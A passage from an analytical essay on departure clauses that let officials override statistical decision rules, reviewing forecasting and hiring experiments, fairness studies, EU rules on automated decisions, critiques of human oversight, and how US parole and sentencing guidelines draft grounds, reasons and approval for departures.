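| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

These errors partly reflect who chose which method, so the tiny advantage of limited adjustment over the strict model means little. The gap between limited and unlimited adjustment is more informative. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute it to people moving further from the model without the limit (7.7 percentiles) than with it (5.0 percentiles).

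Another of their supplementary experiments, with 2,014 people, suggests that the effect has little to do with algorithms in particular. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who would rely on the algorithm from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who would rely on the forecasts of an earlier, non-expert participant from 21 to 41 per cent. People are apparently reluctant to commit in advance to anyone's imperfect forecasts, and a written guideline with no statistics behind it might meet the same resistance.

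These participants all did an unfamiliar task for small sums of money, and none had private information. Dietvorst and colleagues say that a study of professional forecasters would be especially useful. They also accept that tight limits may do harm when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

### A smaller gain and badly aimed corrections

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave the same forecasting task to 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students at ETH Zurich, but had them choose between forecasts from the statistical model and forecasts from another person. The researchers told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the forecasts so that the two never differed by more than 2 percentiles for the same student. One group had to accept the chosen source's forecasts, while the other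 could change them as much as they liked.

People chose the model 66 per cent of the time when the forecast was final and 73 per cent of the time when they could change it. This increase of 7 points is statistically significant but far smaller than the increase of about 40 points in Dietvorst's first experiment. Much of the difference is probably because Dietvorst's participants could refuse the model and rely on themselves, whereas here the only alternative was to rely on a stranger. The choice also mattered less to the group that could make changes, because 40 per cent of the time the researchers gave them the source they had not chosen, and had told them so beforehand.

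The clause made the forecasts slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 when participants could not change them. Participants changed 63 per cent of the forecasts, but they changed the worst ones less often and by less than the others. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the worst quarter of the forecasts, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth. Participants changed 60 per cent of these and 64 per cent of the rest. When they made a change, they moved the worst forecasts by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

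Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". That describes what happened fairly, but the participants had no private information and could not tell from a student's profile that the model had badly misjudged that student. The experiment is much weaker evidence about someone who does have private information, such as a probation officer who has just heard that her client has lost his home.

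People who could change the forecasts also felt more confident in the results (48 out of 100, compared with 41), although their results were worse. If an agency asks its staff whether a departure clause has improved their decisions, they may therefore sincerely say yes when it has not.

### What recruiters want and what they fear

In *The effects of autonomy in mechanical prediction on perceived stakeholder perceptions*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) at the University of Groningen asked 269 people with hiring experience to predict the job performance of 40 applicants. Participants saw each applicant's scores for mental ability and conscientiousness and a rating from an unstructured interview. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four procedures and measured how well the predictions correlated with performance.

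| Procedure | Average correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 0.16 |
| Prescribed rule, which the participant could adjust | 0.28 |
| Rule with weights that the participant chose | 0.31 |
| Prescribed rule, strictly followed | 0.36 |

The adjustable rule did much better than unaided judgment, but the improvement was 40 per cent smaller than the strict rule would have brought.

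Keeping some autonomy had a rather weak positive effect on people's intention to use the procedure, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.28 and a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.56. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Autonomy had a much bigger effect on how people expected others to see them. They thought others would give them more credit for being in control (0.96) and for being competent (0.77).

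This worry has some basis. Budzynski (2022), in *Autonomy-Enhanced-Judgement is a Promising Decision-Tool to Improve Hiring Decisions*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, summarises earlier work by Kevin Nolan and colleagues. They found that coworkers and superiors give managers less credit for a hiring decision if a rule produced it, and that managers expect this and avoid rules because of it. Meehl suggested in 1986 that professionals feared losing their value to their organisation, which he called the threat of technological unemployment. A departure clause may ease the worry because the manager still visibly makes the decision. But it also gives her a motive to depart that has nothing to do with the applicant, since a manager who never departs may look as if she contributes nothing.

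Two earlier experiments found a stronger effect on willingness, but with students instead of recruiters. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2021), in *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, asked 150 and then 192 students to predict the first-year grades of university applicants. Participants preferred every procedure that left them some autonomy to strictly following the best statistical model. Choosing one set of weights for all applicants had an advantage of 0.54 in the first experiment and 0.81 in the second. But participants only had to imagine following the model strictly, and people may dislike an imagined restriction more than a real one. The model's predictions were always more accurate than the participants'. The published article, *The Autonomy-validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures*, reports that the preferred procedures were in general only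 slightly more accurate than unaided judgment.

Letting decision-makers choose a rule's weights is a serious alternative to a departure clause. They set the weights once, before any applicant arrives, and the same weights then apply to everyone. In the hiring experiment, this was slightly more accurate than letting people adjust a better rule case by case. Budzynski also reports that Nolan and Scott Highhouse found managers most willing to use a rule when the organisation fixed the criteria and the managers chose the weights. An agency that wants its staff to accept a rule could therefore involve them in designing it and keep the departure clause for unusual cases.

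A departure clause may also fail to address people's main reasons for not using a formula. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 93 people involved in hiring, mostly in Germany, and asked those who did not always use a formula why. The most common reason was that they could not or did not want to put all their information into numbers (35 per cent), followed by having no formula available (30 per cent) and expecting that supervisors, colleagues or others would not accept one (24 per cent). Only 3 per cent mentioned a loss of professional status. In a second survey of 230 people, mostly in the United States, 23 per cent mentioned status and 23 per cent mentioned autonomy. But only 7 per cent of that sample could correctly classify three simple examples after reading an explanation of what a formula was, and the researchers put more trust in the first survey.

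A departure clause could help a manager who cannot put everything into numbers, though not one who has no formula. She could use the formula for what it covers and depart from it when it leaves out something important. Some Dutch psychologists in the researchers' focus groups proposed nearly the same thing, suggesting that a formula be treated as a default that people could change if they argued for the change.

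Training is another way to encourage people to use formulas. In *Marvin Neumann*, a profile published by the Dutch graduate school IOPS, Neumann summarises his 2023 doctoral thesis and says that the effect of training soon wore off, whereas autonomy worked in three studies. Neumann, Niessen and Meijer (2025) again conclude that autonomy encourages people to use formulas, but their overview, *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie*, covers the thesis research and so is not a replication.

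### People who would have used the rule anyway

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore dispute the premise that people resist algorithms. In experiments they published in 2019 under the title *Algorithm appreciation*, ordinary people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. In one experiment, as Sele and Chugunova report, 88 per cent chose an algorithm over another person. If people already like algorithms, a departure clause has little resistance to overcome and will mainly let them spoil good forecasts.

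Sele and Chugunova's results give this objection some support, since two thirds of their participants chose the model even when they could not change its forecasts. They think Logg's figure was higher partly because the algorithm in her study was almost perfect. But in both studies the alternative was another person, and people generally trust their own judgment more than a stranger's. An officer who has to follow a risk score gives up her own judgment. When Dietvorst had people choose between their own judgment and a model they could not adjust, most chose their own judgment.

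Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Most people who work under departure clauses are professionals of this kind. In Dietvorst's 2015 study, participants were willing to use an algorithm until they saw it err, so staff may welcome a new rule but turn against it after a year of visible mistakes. This seems to have happened at the veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that gave up Goldberg's rule.

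Both sides can be right about different workplaces. In Dietvorst's experiments, 32 per cent of people accepted the strict model in the laboratory and 47 per cent accepted it online, although the task was the same. An agency cannot assume that its own acceptance rate will be close to either figure, and the value of a departure clause depends heavily on that rate.

### Weighing use against accuracy

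Suppose an agency has a rule with an average error of 15 when followed strictly. Half of the staff use it, and the others rely on their own judgment, with an average error of 25. The agency then adds a departure clause. Three quarters of the staff now use the rule, but their departures raise their average error to 17. If the remaining staff still have an average error of 25, the average across all staff falls from 20 to 19, so the gain in use outweighs the loss in accuracy.

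| | Share using the rule | Error of those who use it | Error of those who do not | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 50% | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Rule with a clause | 75% | 17 | 25 | 19 |

The clause makes the rule worse and the agency's decisions better. To see when this happens, let *u* be the share of staff who use the rule, *E* their average error, and *H* the average error of unaided judgment. The average error over all staff is

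*uE* + (1 − *u*)*H* = *H* − *u*(*H* − *E*).

The last term is how much the rule reduces the average error compared with a rule that everybody ignores. The strict rule reduces it by half of 10, which is 5, and the rule with a clause reduces it by three quarters of 8, which is 6. The two rules would do equally well if the clause raised use to only 62.5 per cent, since 5 divided by 8 is 0.625. The strict rule would do better if more than 60 per cent of the staff were willing to use it. If the agency could make everyone follow the strict rule, the average error would be 15 and adding the clause would only increase it.

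The calculation assumes that the people who refuse the rule are off by 25 on average in both situations. If the clause mainly leads staff who were already good judges to accept the rule, it reduces error by less than calculated, and if it mainly leads the worst ones to accept it, the reduction is larger. An officer who accepts the rule but departs from it in every case still has an error of 25, even if the agency's records count that officer as using it.

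We can roughly repeat this calculation with Dietvorst's figures by combining the shares from the second experiment with the errors from the second round of the third. The average error would be about 21.5 percentiles if 47 per cent of people used the strict model, and about 19.8 if 71 per cent used the model with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles. Unlimited adjustment reduces accuracy more, so about 70 per cent of people would have to use that version to match the strict model's average error.

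The hiring experiment is less favourable to a clause. Compared with unaided judgment, the strict rule raised the correlation with performance by 0.20 and the adjustable rule by 0.12. If half of a company's recruiters would use the strict rule, about 83 per cent would have to use the adjustable one to produce the same average gain. If recruiters chose the rule's weights themselves, 67 per cent would be enough. Neumann and colleagues measured intentions, not actual use, so we do not know whether a clause could persuade 83 per cent of recruiters to use the rule.

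### Why parole tables spread in the 1970s

The history of parole seems at first to support the acceptance argument, because parole boards appear to have accepted prediction once it came with a departure clause. Burgess published his count of favourable factors in 1928, and Illinois began to use such predictions in the 1930s, but for decades few other parole boards did. Statistical scores spread only after the US Board of Parole introduced its guidelines in the 1970s. The Board presented these as a way to structure its examiners' discretion, not to remove it.

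Boards had always been free to depart from the older tables, which counts against this explanation. A table like Burgess's gave a man's chance of success on parole, and the board could weigh that figure as it liked or ignore it. If freedom to depart were enough to make boards adopt a statistical tool, they would have adopted the tables in the 1930s. The guidelines of the 1970s left examiners with less freedom, because they now had to give reasons for decisions outside the range. The clause therefore explains, at most, why the Board was willing to accept a rule that constrained it.

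By then, prisoners, courts and critics of the parole system were also pressing boards to explain why similar prisoners served very different terms. Boards that relied on their members' experience had no answer, unlike those that could point to a published range. In 1976 Congress wrote the guidelines into federal law and allowed departures for good cause, with written reasons. After that, use of the guidelines in the federal system no longer depended on whether examiners liked them.

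The guidelines were also more useful to a board than a table of success rates. Burgess's count estimated only a prisoner's risk, whereas the federal grid also took account of the offence and indicated how long he should serve, which the board had to decide.

Finally, the Board had a large part in making the rule. Its members worked with the researchers, and the grid reflected their own past decisions, so following it meant doing roughly what they already did. Their involvement resembles the procedure in which Neumann's participants chose their own weights, and it may have won the rule as much acceptance as the departure clause did. The Board never tried the grid without the clause, so nobody knows how its examiners would have reacted.

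## Whether the people judged see such a rule as fairer

In the 1970s, prisoners and courts asked parole boards why similar men served different terms. The examiners' satisfaction with their guidelines did not answer that question. People judged under a rule have their own reasons to want a departure clause, and some reasons to object to one.

If the grid alone fixed the term of the car thief with 7 points on the federal score, he could tell the examiners that his brother had offered him a job, but they could not act on it. A departure clause lets an examiner listen to him, act on what he says, and treat him as an individual rather than as one of many men with 7 points. If she departs from the grid, she has to give reasons. With the clause, he also knows that a particular person is answerable for the decision.

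A departure clause makes all this possible but guarantees little of it. An examiner can have the power to depart from the grid without ever meeting the prisoner, and a duty to explain departures does not entitle a prisoner whose case follows the grid to an explanation.

These ideas come largely from research on procedural justice, or how people judge the way authorities make decisions. The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker pioneered this research in the 1970s, and the psychologist Tom Tyler later applied it to the police and the courts. The research suggests that people care about the procedure as well as the result, and that they are more likely to accept an unfavourable result as fair if they had more influence over the procedure. Tyler also links fair procedures to people's willingness to obey the law.

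People may want a say because they hope to change the result, or because being listened to shows that the authorities respect them. An agency could show this respect by holding a hearing, even if it then followed the rule every time. The hearing could change the result only if there were a departure clause or an appeal.

### A person who looks at every case, or only at some

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate three kinds of public decision: where police should search everyone for weapons, which pupils a school should admit, and where officials should settle refugees. Each decision depended on a forecast, such as a pupil's chance of graduating. The researchers compared four ways of dividing the work between a person and a computer, and showed each participant only one. Participants rated its fairness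 from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair) without learning how any case turned out.

| Who assesses the case | Policing | School admissions | Refugee matching | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A computer, and always a person too | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Usually a computer alone, sometimes a person too | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| A computer alone, which nobody can overrule | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

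The first row describes unaided judgment, and the last describes a strictly followed rule. The third row comes closest to a rule with a seldom-used departure clause. Participants rated it 0.20 points fairer than the computer alone, a small difference given that individual answers typically vary by about 1.5 points. The difference is statistically significant for the three settings together, but it could be due to chance in policing and refugee matching when each is considered separately. Participants rated the seldom-used clause about as fair as unaided judgment overall, but less fair in school admissions.

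Participants gave the highest ratings when a person analysed every case. That person and the one who looked only sometimes both had full discretion over the final decision, so the extra 0.36 points reflect the attention each case received. An agency whose officers consider every case but hardly ever depart might score close to the second row. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it tested a person who rarely looks at cases, and the researchers did not tell participants how often anyone disagreed with the computer.

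Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants how accurate they thought each arrangement was. They rated the computer with constant human analysis the most accurate and saw no real difference between a computer alone and a person alone. The evidence on formulas suggests that they underrated the computer. Their beliefs about accuracy explained much of why they preferred the computer with constant human analysis to a person alone, but not why they disliked the computer alone.

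### Supervising, deciding and hearing objections

Involving a bank employee made no such difference in an experiment by Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), reported in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. The researchers told 267 people about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had rejected. In some versions a computer had decided alone, and in others an employee checked the cases in which the computer was unsure. Some versions also let Kim contest the decision, either by sending objections and new information or by asking a different person to make a new decision.

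The employee had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the procedure was. The data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The chance to contest the decision clearly raised the fairness ratings, and both ways of contesting it raised them by about the same amount.

The researchers also asked separately whether Kim had a voice and whether Kim could influence the outcome, on a scale from −3 to 3.

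| Kim's options after the rejection | Had a voice | Could influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a different person to decide | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Contesting improved people's sense that Kim had a voice more than their sense that Kim could change anything, but the average answer to both questions stayed negative. A right to contest is a form of appeal, not a departure clause. An agency that wants the people it judges to see its rule as fair may therefore gain more from a good appeal process than from a departure clause those people never hear about.

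Some of the same researchers later found that human involvement had a large effect. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) described a city's search for illegal holiday rentals to 223 people. In one version, a computer assessed a reported flat and the owner automatically received a warning letter. In the other, the computer flagged the flat, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided whether to send the letter. People rated the procedure with the civil servant 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. They also thought the decision-maker in that version was more capable, was more principled and had more goodwill towards the owner, though they still rated the civil servant's goodwill below the midpoint.

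Yurrita and colleagues think the person's role may explain the contrast. The bank employee supervised a computer that normally made the decision, while the civil servant received advice from the computer and made the decision herself. This fits the higher ratings that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found for a person who analyses every case. But the loan and rental experiments also differed in other ways. In the rental experiment, for example, people rated the decision-maker's ability and goodwill just before they rated fairness, which may have drawn their attention to the absence of a person.

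Before that experiment, the researchers interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes. Eight thought civil servants could correct the computer's mistakes, and six thought a computer could not consider context or let an owner argue. One accepted that some owners lie, but said that with a civil servant "you still give the owner a chance to at least defend and argue." Yurrita reports in a separate article that, when contesting a decision, the interviewees wanted help making their case and wanted responsibility to lie with the right people.

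### What reasons add

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested how giving reasons for a decision affects its perceived fairness, using 4,250 participants chosen to resemble the German population. They read official letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Half of the letters carried an official's signature, and the other half stated that the decision was fully automated. The letters also differed in the kind of explanation they gave, and some gave none. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with no explanation.

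| Explanation in the letter | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| The decision follows "the applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria, and why this case had this result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Without reasons, people rated the automated decision about 0.6 points less fair than the signed one. With reasons about the individual case, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points, and in the university setting it nearly disappeared. People also rated an automated decision with individual reasons about 0.6 points fairer than a signed decision without reasons, so giving individual reasons raised perceived fairness more than adding a signature did.

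This affects what a departure clause can achieve, because many clauses require reasons only for departures. At the departure rate of early 1975, such a clause would have left 84 per cent of federal prisoners without individual reasons. An agency can also explain ordinary decisions, whether or not its rule has a departure clause.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has several exceptions, but where an automated decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

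In the Schufa case, which concerned a German credit agency, the EU's highest court had to decide what counts as a solely automated decision under Article 22. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) explains that a process still counts as solely automated if the human decision "draws strongly" on the computer's output. On this reading, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by having a person merely accept the recommendation. A departure clause therefore helps an agency comply only if staff really consider whether to use it. Article 22 does not apply to examiners who add up points by hand, because the processing is not automated.

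Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about high-risk AI systems, which include many used in education and employment. Their makers must design them so that a person can oversee them effectively and can disregard or reverse their output. As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted an amendment to the Act on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). According to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, the amendment sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

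Article 22 is in force, but its wording may change because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. Writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The Digital Omnibus and the stability of Europe's data governance framework* that this "simplification" alters basic safeguards on automated decisions. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) said the two halves of the Digital Omnibus package had diverged sharply after negotiators agreed on the AI half in May. Anyone drafting a clause for use in the EU should check the current text of Article 22.

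### Green's objection to human oversight

Laws like these assume that a person can tell when the computer is wrong, which Ben Green disputes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, of which 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that people generally cannot do what any of these policies expect. They often defer to a computer that is wrong, and when they depart from its advice they usually make the decision worse. Checking a forecast can also be harder than making one, yet agencies give the checking to the people whose forecasts the computer was supposed to improve on.

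If so, requiring a person to oversee a bad tool makes it look safe without making it safer. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, but trusted judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them.

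Green also argues that human oversight shifts the blame to front-line staff. After a mistaken facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and the detective faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green thinks this problem would remain even if oversight worked.

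He proposes that agencies justify each tool in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. If an agency does not trust a tool without frequent departures, or if the tool leaves out something essential, the agency should improve the tool or stop using it.

That advice is hard to apply to broken-leg cases, because every rule will miss some of them. If an agency drops a rule for that reason, it may have to rely on unaided judgment, which predicted much less accurately than an adjustable rule in Neumann and colleagues' hiring experiment. Green's evidence that departures usually do harm is a reason to limit them, but it does not show that the agency would do better without the rule.

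Correcting errors is also only one possible reason to involve a person. Züger and colleagues summarise the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's list of nine roles, which includes justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity and taking responsibility. They add handling special cases, based on their own study of consumer lending. Someone who never improves a forecast may still fill some of these roles well. But Crootof shares Green's worry about blame, and criticises organisations that use people to absorb liability without training them or explaining their role.

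Green leaves room for better oversight, calling its limits an open empirical question. He suggests having people make a preliminary decision before they see the computer's, and wants researchers to test requirements for written reasons and a supervisor's approval. He also cites an evaluation of a child protection tool in which staff caught many of its errors.

His survey also shows that some official guidance gives staff an incentive to depart from the rule, because it warns that their decisions may count as solely automated if they agree with the computer too often. A very low departure rate can mean that nobody is paying attention, or that the rule is good and true exceptions are rare. Staff who depart more often just to prove that they are involved will mostly create false alarms.

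### Treating like cases alike

Agencies want both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of discretion, but Green points out that more of one means less of the other. Many people think fairness requires above all that like cases get like decisions. Suppose a second car thief also has 7 points and a job offer from his brother. The first man's examiner releases him four months early because of the job, but the second man's examiner keeps to the range. The second man has good reason to feel wronged, even though the departure treats the first as an individual.

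A departure can be consistent with treating like cases alike. A prisoner who can no longer walk after a stroke differs from others with the same score, so following the grid would treat unlike cases alike. Departures become unfair when the fact that justified one is also present in other cases where nobody acted on it. An examiner cannot rule this out from one file, and the same problem arose with the talented applicants in Oregon. Two federal parole regions used the clause in nearly opposite ways in 1979, so a prisoner's prospects may have depended on where he was held. Departures for listed categories carry less of this risk because everyone in a category gets the same treatment.

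In the loan experiment, adding the bank employee slightly lowered ratings of how consistent and unbiased the process was. In written comments, 39 of the 267 participants said that using a computer helped remove human bias, and 17 wanted the bank to consider personal circumstances.

Preferences may also depend on who has the discretion. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants considered a school admissions board clearly fairer than a computer, but saw no difference in fairness between a police officer and a computer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also cite a 2021 experiment by Miller and Keiser, in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had too few Black officers. People who distrust the officials may see a strict rule as protection and a departure clause as a way around it, especially if the agency does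 not check which groups benefit from departures.

### A benefit or a deception

If a departure clause makes people feel more fairly treated but makes decisions no better, or even slightly worse, its defenders can still argue that being heard and getting an explanation are worth having in themselves. A prisoner who has to spend another year inside may reasonably care whether anyone listened to him first. If Tyler is right that people who feel fairly treated are more likely to obey the law, the clause might also improve outcomes without improving forecasts, for example by making parolees more willing to keep to their conditions. The vignette experiments cannot confirm this, because participants read about invented cases and nobody observed whether people complied.

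Critics can point out that even an empty assurance can make a decision seem fairer. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, adding an uninformative sentence saying that officials had followed the applicable regulations raised the perceived fairness of signed decisions nearly half as much as a real explanation did. An agency could similarly use a departure clause to assure people that an officer has the final say, even if she approves every recommendation unread. People who feel fairly treated may also be less likely to appeal, so wrong decisions could stand.

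People who think the procedure fair might change their minds if they knew how it worked. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants preferred even occasional human involvement to a computer alone, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate participants thought each arrangement was. The preference therefore does not seem to rest only on a mistaken belief that people make better forecasts, although the researchers did not test the effect of correcting that belief. A prisoner who spoke to an examiner and received her true reasons would lose nothing by learning that she seldom departs from the rule. But he would have a legitimate complaint if he accepted his term because he believed she had considered his case, and then learned that she had only signed the form.

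## Drafting the clause: grounds, reasons, approval and limits

Section 2.20 of the US federal parole regulations calls its ranges of months "merely guidelines" and allows decisions "either above or below" them where the circumstances warrant. It also lets a clinical evaluation of risk override the salient factor score. This very short departure clause does not specify which circumstances count, whether anyone else has to agree, or how far an examiner may go. The U.S. Parole Commission (2003) answered most of these questions in a manual for its staff. Its *Guidelines for D.C. Code offenders*, section 2.80 of the same regulations, put more of the answers into the rule itself. They cover prisoners sentenced under District of Columbia law and were still in force in February 2026.

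The Ohio Parole Board (2007) uses looser wording in its manual, which gives a range of months for the typical or "heartland" case and calls it "a suggested starting point of analysis". The board must explain every recommendation, but the manual does not require it to explain why it left the range. Ohio's chart is therefore closer to advice than to a rule with a departure clause.

### Open or listed grounds

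A closed list of grounds makes departures predictable and easy to check. But it cannot include facts that nobody has anticipated, and the argument that a clause improves accuracy is strongest for rare facts of that kind. If a drafter can describe a ground precisely enough to list it, she can often build it into the rule instead, as a listed-category departure or another item in the score. An entirely open clause allows too much, because an examiner could depart from the rule on a feeling that a prisoner has changed.

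Section 2.80 combines a general test with examples. The Commission may depart in "unusual circumstances", meaning facts about the case that matter to the parole decision and that the guidelines do not fully cover. The examples that count against a prisoner include unusually persistent failure under supervision and unusual cruelty to the victim. Those in his favour include a record of only minor offences and clearly exceptional achievement in prison programmes. Neither list is exhaustive. The 2003 manual gives similar examples for section 2.20 and adds that examiners need not depart just because one of them applies.

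A test of unusualness works only if the decision-maker knows what is usual. According to the manual, most prisoners with a salient factor score of zero have eight to twelve earlier convictions and six to nine earlier commitments to custody. A file with ten convictions is therefore ordinary for that score, though it may shock an examiner. An agency can draw up a similar profile for every score from records it already holds.

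The US federal sentencing guidelines had a more elaborate scheme. They set a sentencing range in months from the offence and the defendant's criminal record. Until November 2025 they also contained many departure provisions, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025) reprints. Judges could never depart because of race, sex, religion or a disadvantaged upbringing. Employment record was "not ordinarily relevant", so only an exceptional one could justify a departure. Judges could also depart for a circumstance the guidelines had not identified, but the Commission expected them to do so rarely.

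Family responsibilities were another discouraged ground, and the guidelines set four conditions for using them. A sentence within the range had to cause a substantial, direct and specific loss of essential care. The loss had to go well beyond the harm that prison ordinarily does to a family. There also had to be no reasonably available programme that could make up for the loss, and the departure had to address it. If the defendant was the only carer for a disabled child, cutting a ten-year sentence to nine would probably have failed the last condition, because the child would still have lost the carer for most of its childhood. Drafters can use conditions like these for any ground that is sometimes valid but that nearly everybody could plead.

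### Facts that the score already contains

If a score already deducts points for earlier convictions, an examiner who lengthens a prisoner's term because of those convictions counts them twice. The lens model studies also give little reason to think the examiner will weigh them better than the formula did.

In US parole law, double counting is illegal as well as unwise. In *Caporale v. Gasele* (1991), a union officer convicted over kickbacks argued before the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the Parole Commission had double counted in his case. The Commission had put his offence in the sixth severity category because it brought in more than a million dollars. With a salient factor score of 10, his range was 40 to 52 months, but the Commission set 72. The court agreed that double counting violates the Parole Act, but found none here. The Commission had given different reasons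 for leaving the range: the sum was more than twice what the sixth category required, some of the money was meant for organised crime, and he had betrayed a position of trust.

The first of those reasons is the most instructive because it concerns a fact that the rule had counted only in part, as scores often do. The version of the salient factor score in the 2003 manual gives zero points for either four or 20 earlier convictions, so the other 16 are information the score has not used. The score also does not count how serious the convictions were, and the manual says that a prisoner may be a better risk if his low score comes entirely from trivial offences.

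The manual is stricter about departures for repeated parole failure, because the score already counts returns to prison of more than 30 days as commitments. Examiners may depart on this ground only if the prisoner has at least two revocations on his current sentence and more than nine commitments in total. The sentencing guidelines had a general version of this test, under which a judge could depart because of a fact already counted only if it was present to a degree substantially above or below what is ordinary for the offence. The robbery guideline already allowed for an injured victim, for example, so one injury did not justify a departure, but injuries to several people might.

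Ohio's manual lists a history of convictions and an earlier prison term among the factors that suggest future crime, although its risk score already includes prior convictions and commitments. A board member could therefore count the same record against a prisoner twice while following the manual.

### Written reasons and proof

The 2003 manual requires examiners to state the specific facts that distinguish a case from the typical one, in enough detail for someone who does not know the case to understand. One of its model reasons, for example, includes the fact that investors lost over $25 million in five years, rather than just calling the offence aggravated. Examiners who cite a judge's or prosecutor's recommendation must also give the facts and reasoning behind it, so that a reader can check whether the recommendation was sound.

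The law requires much less explanation when examiners follow the range. In *Brach v. Nelson* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut held that a notice was sufficient in such cases if it gave the two ratings, the term, the range and the conclusion that no departure was warranted. Prisoners in ordinary cases thus learn little about their own case, although Henning and Langenbach found that individual reasons make decisions seem considerably fairer.

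This difference also makes departing more work than following the rule, which may discourage careless departures but also keep a tired examiner from acting on a true exception. The manual partly corrects for this by telling examiners to consider in every case whether there is good cause to depart. An agency could go further and require a one-sentence explanation whenever it denies a prisoner's request for a departure.

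The facts behind a departure need more checking than the facts in a score, because nobody has coded them under fixed instructions. Without a standard for judging them, a rumour could outweigh every item in the score. Under the federal rules, the Commission must tell the prisoner what information it has and let him respond. If he disputes it, the Commission may rely only on the version that is more likely than not to be true. Under the manual, examiners should look for specific allegations, corroboration and a credible source.

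### A supervisor's approval

An agency can require a second person to approve departures, as US federal probation does, or to approve every decision. For prisoners from the District of Columbia, the U.S. Parole Commission adopted a rule requiring two commissioners to agree on all final decisions. Requiring approval for every decision takes more staff time, but it does not make departures harder to approve than other decisions.

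The value of approval depends on how well the supervisor can tell good departures from bad ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, departures in 16 exceptions and 49 ordinary cases produced 8.5 fewer correct decisions than the strict rule. If a supervisor rejects two of the 16 and 29 of the 49, the remaining departures gain 14 correct decisions in the exceptions and lose ten in the 20 ordinary cases, at half a decision per case. The clause then produces four more correct decisions than the strict rule. If she rejected half of each group at random, she would only halve the original loss. She will distinguish good departures from bad ones much more easily if the written reasons contain facts she can verify.

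Approval rules can also favour one outcome. When an Ohio panel wants to release somebody serving a life sentence or a sentence for a sexual offence, it must refer the case for a majority vote of the board. It can keep the same person in prison and set another hearing date without that vote, so an unsure panel will find it easier to keep the person in prison. Drafters can avoid this effect by requiring approval for both outcomes or for neither.

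### Direction and size

Private information can support a longer or a shorter term, so a clause meant to improve accuracy should normally allow departures in both directions. A one-way clause also changes the average term. If examiners add 12 months in 10 per cent of cases and cannot subtract any, it rises by 1.2 months. An agency that wants longer terms could spread the increase more evenly by changing the ranges.

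Some rules nevertheless make it easier to depart in one direction than the other. Ohio's ranges begin at the minimum sentence, and the board cannot release anyone earlier, so it can depart only by keeping people in prison longer. In federal sentencing for sexual offences and crimes against children, judges could go below the range only on listed grounds, but could go above it on other grounds too. A one-way clause makes sense if one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, provided the rule's cut-offs do not already account for the difference.

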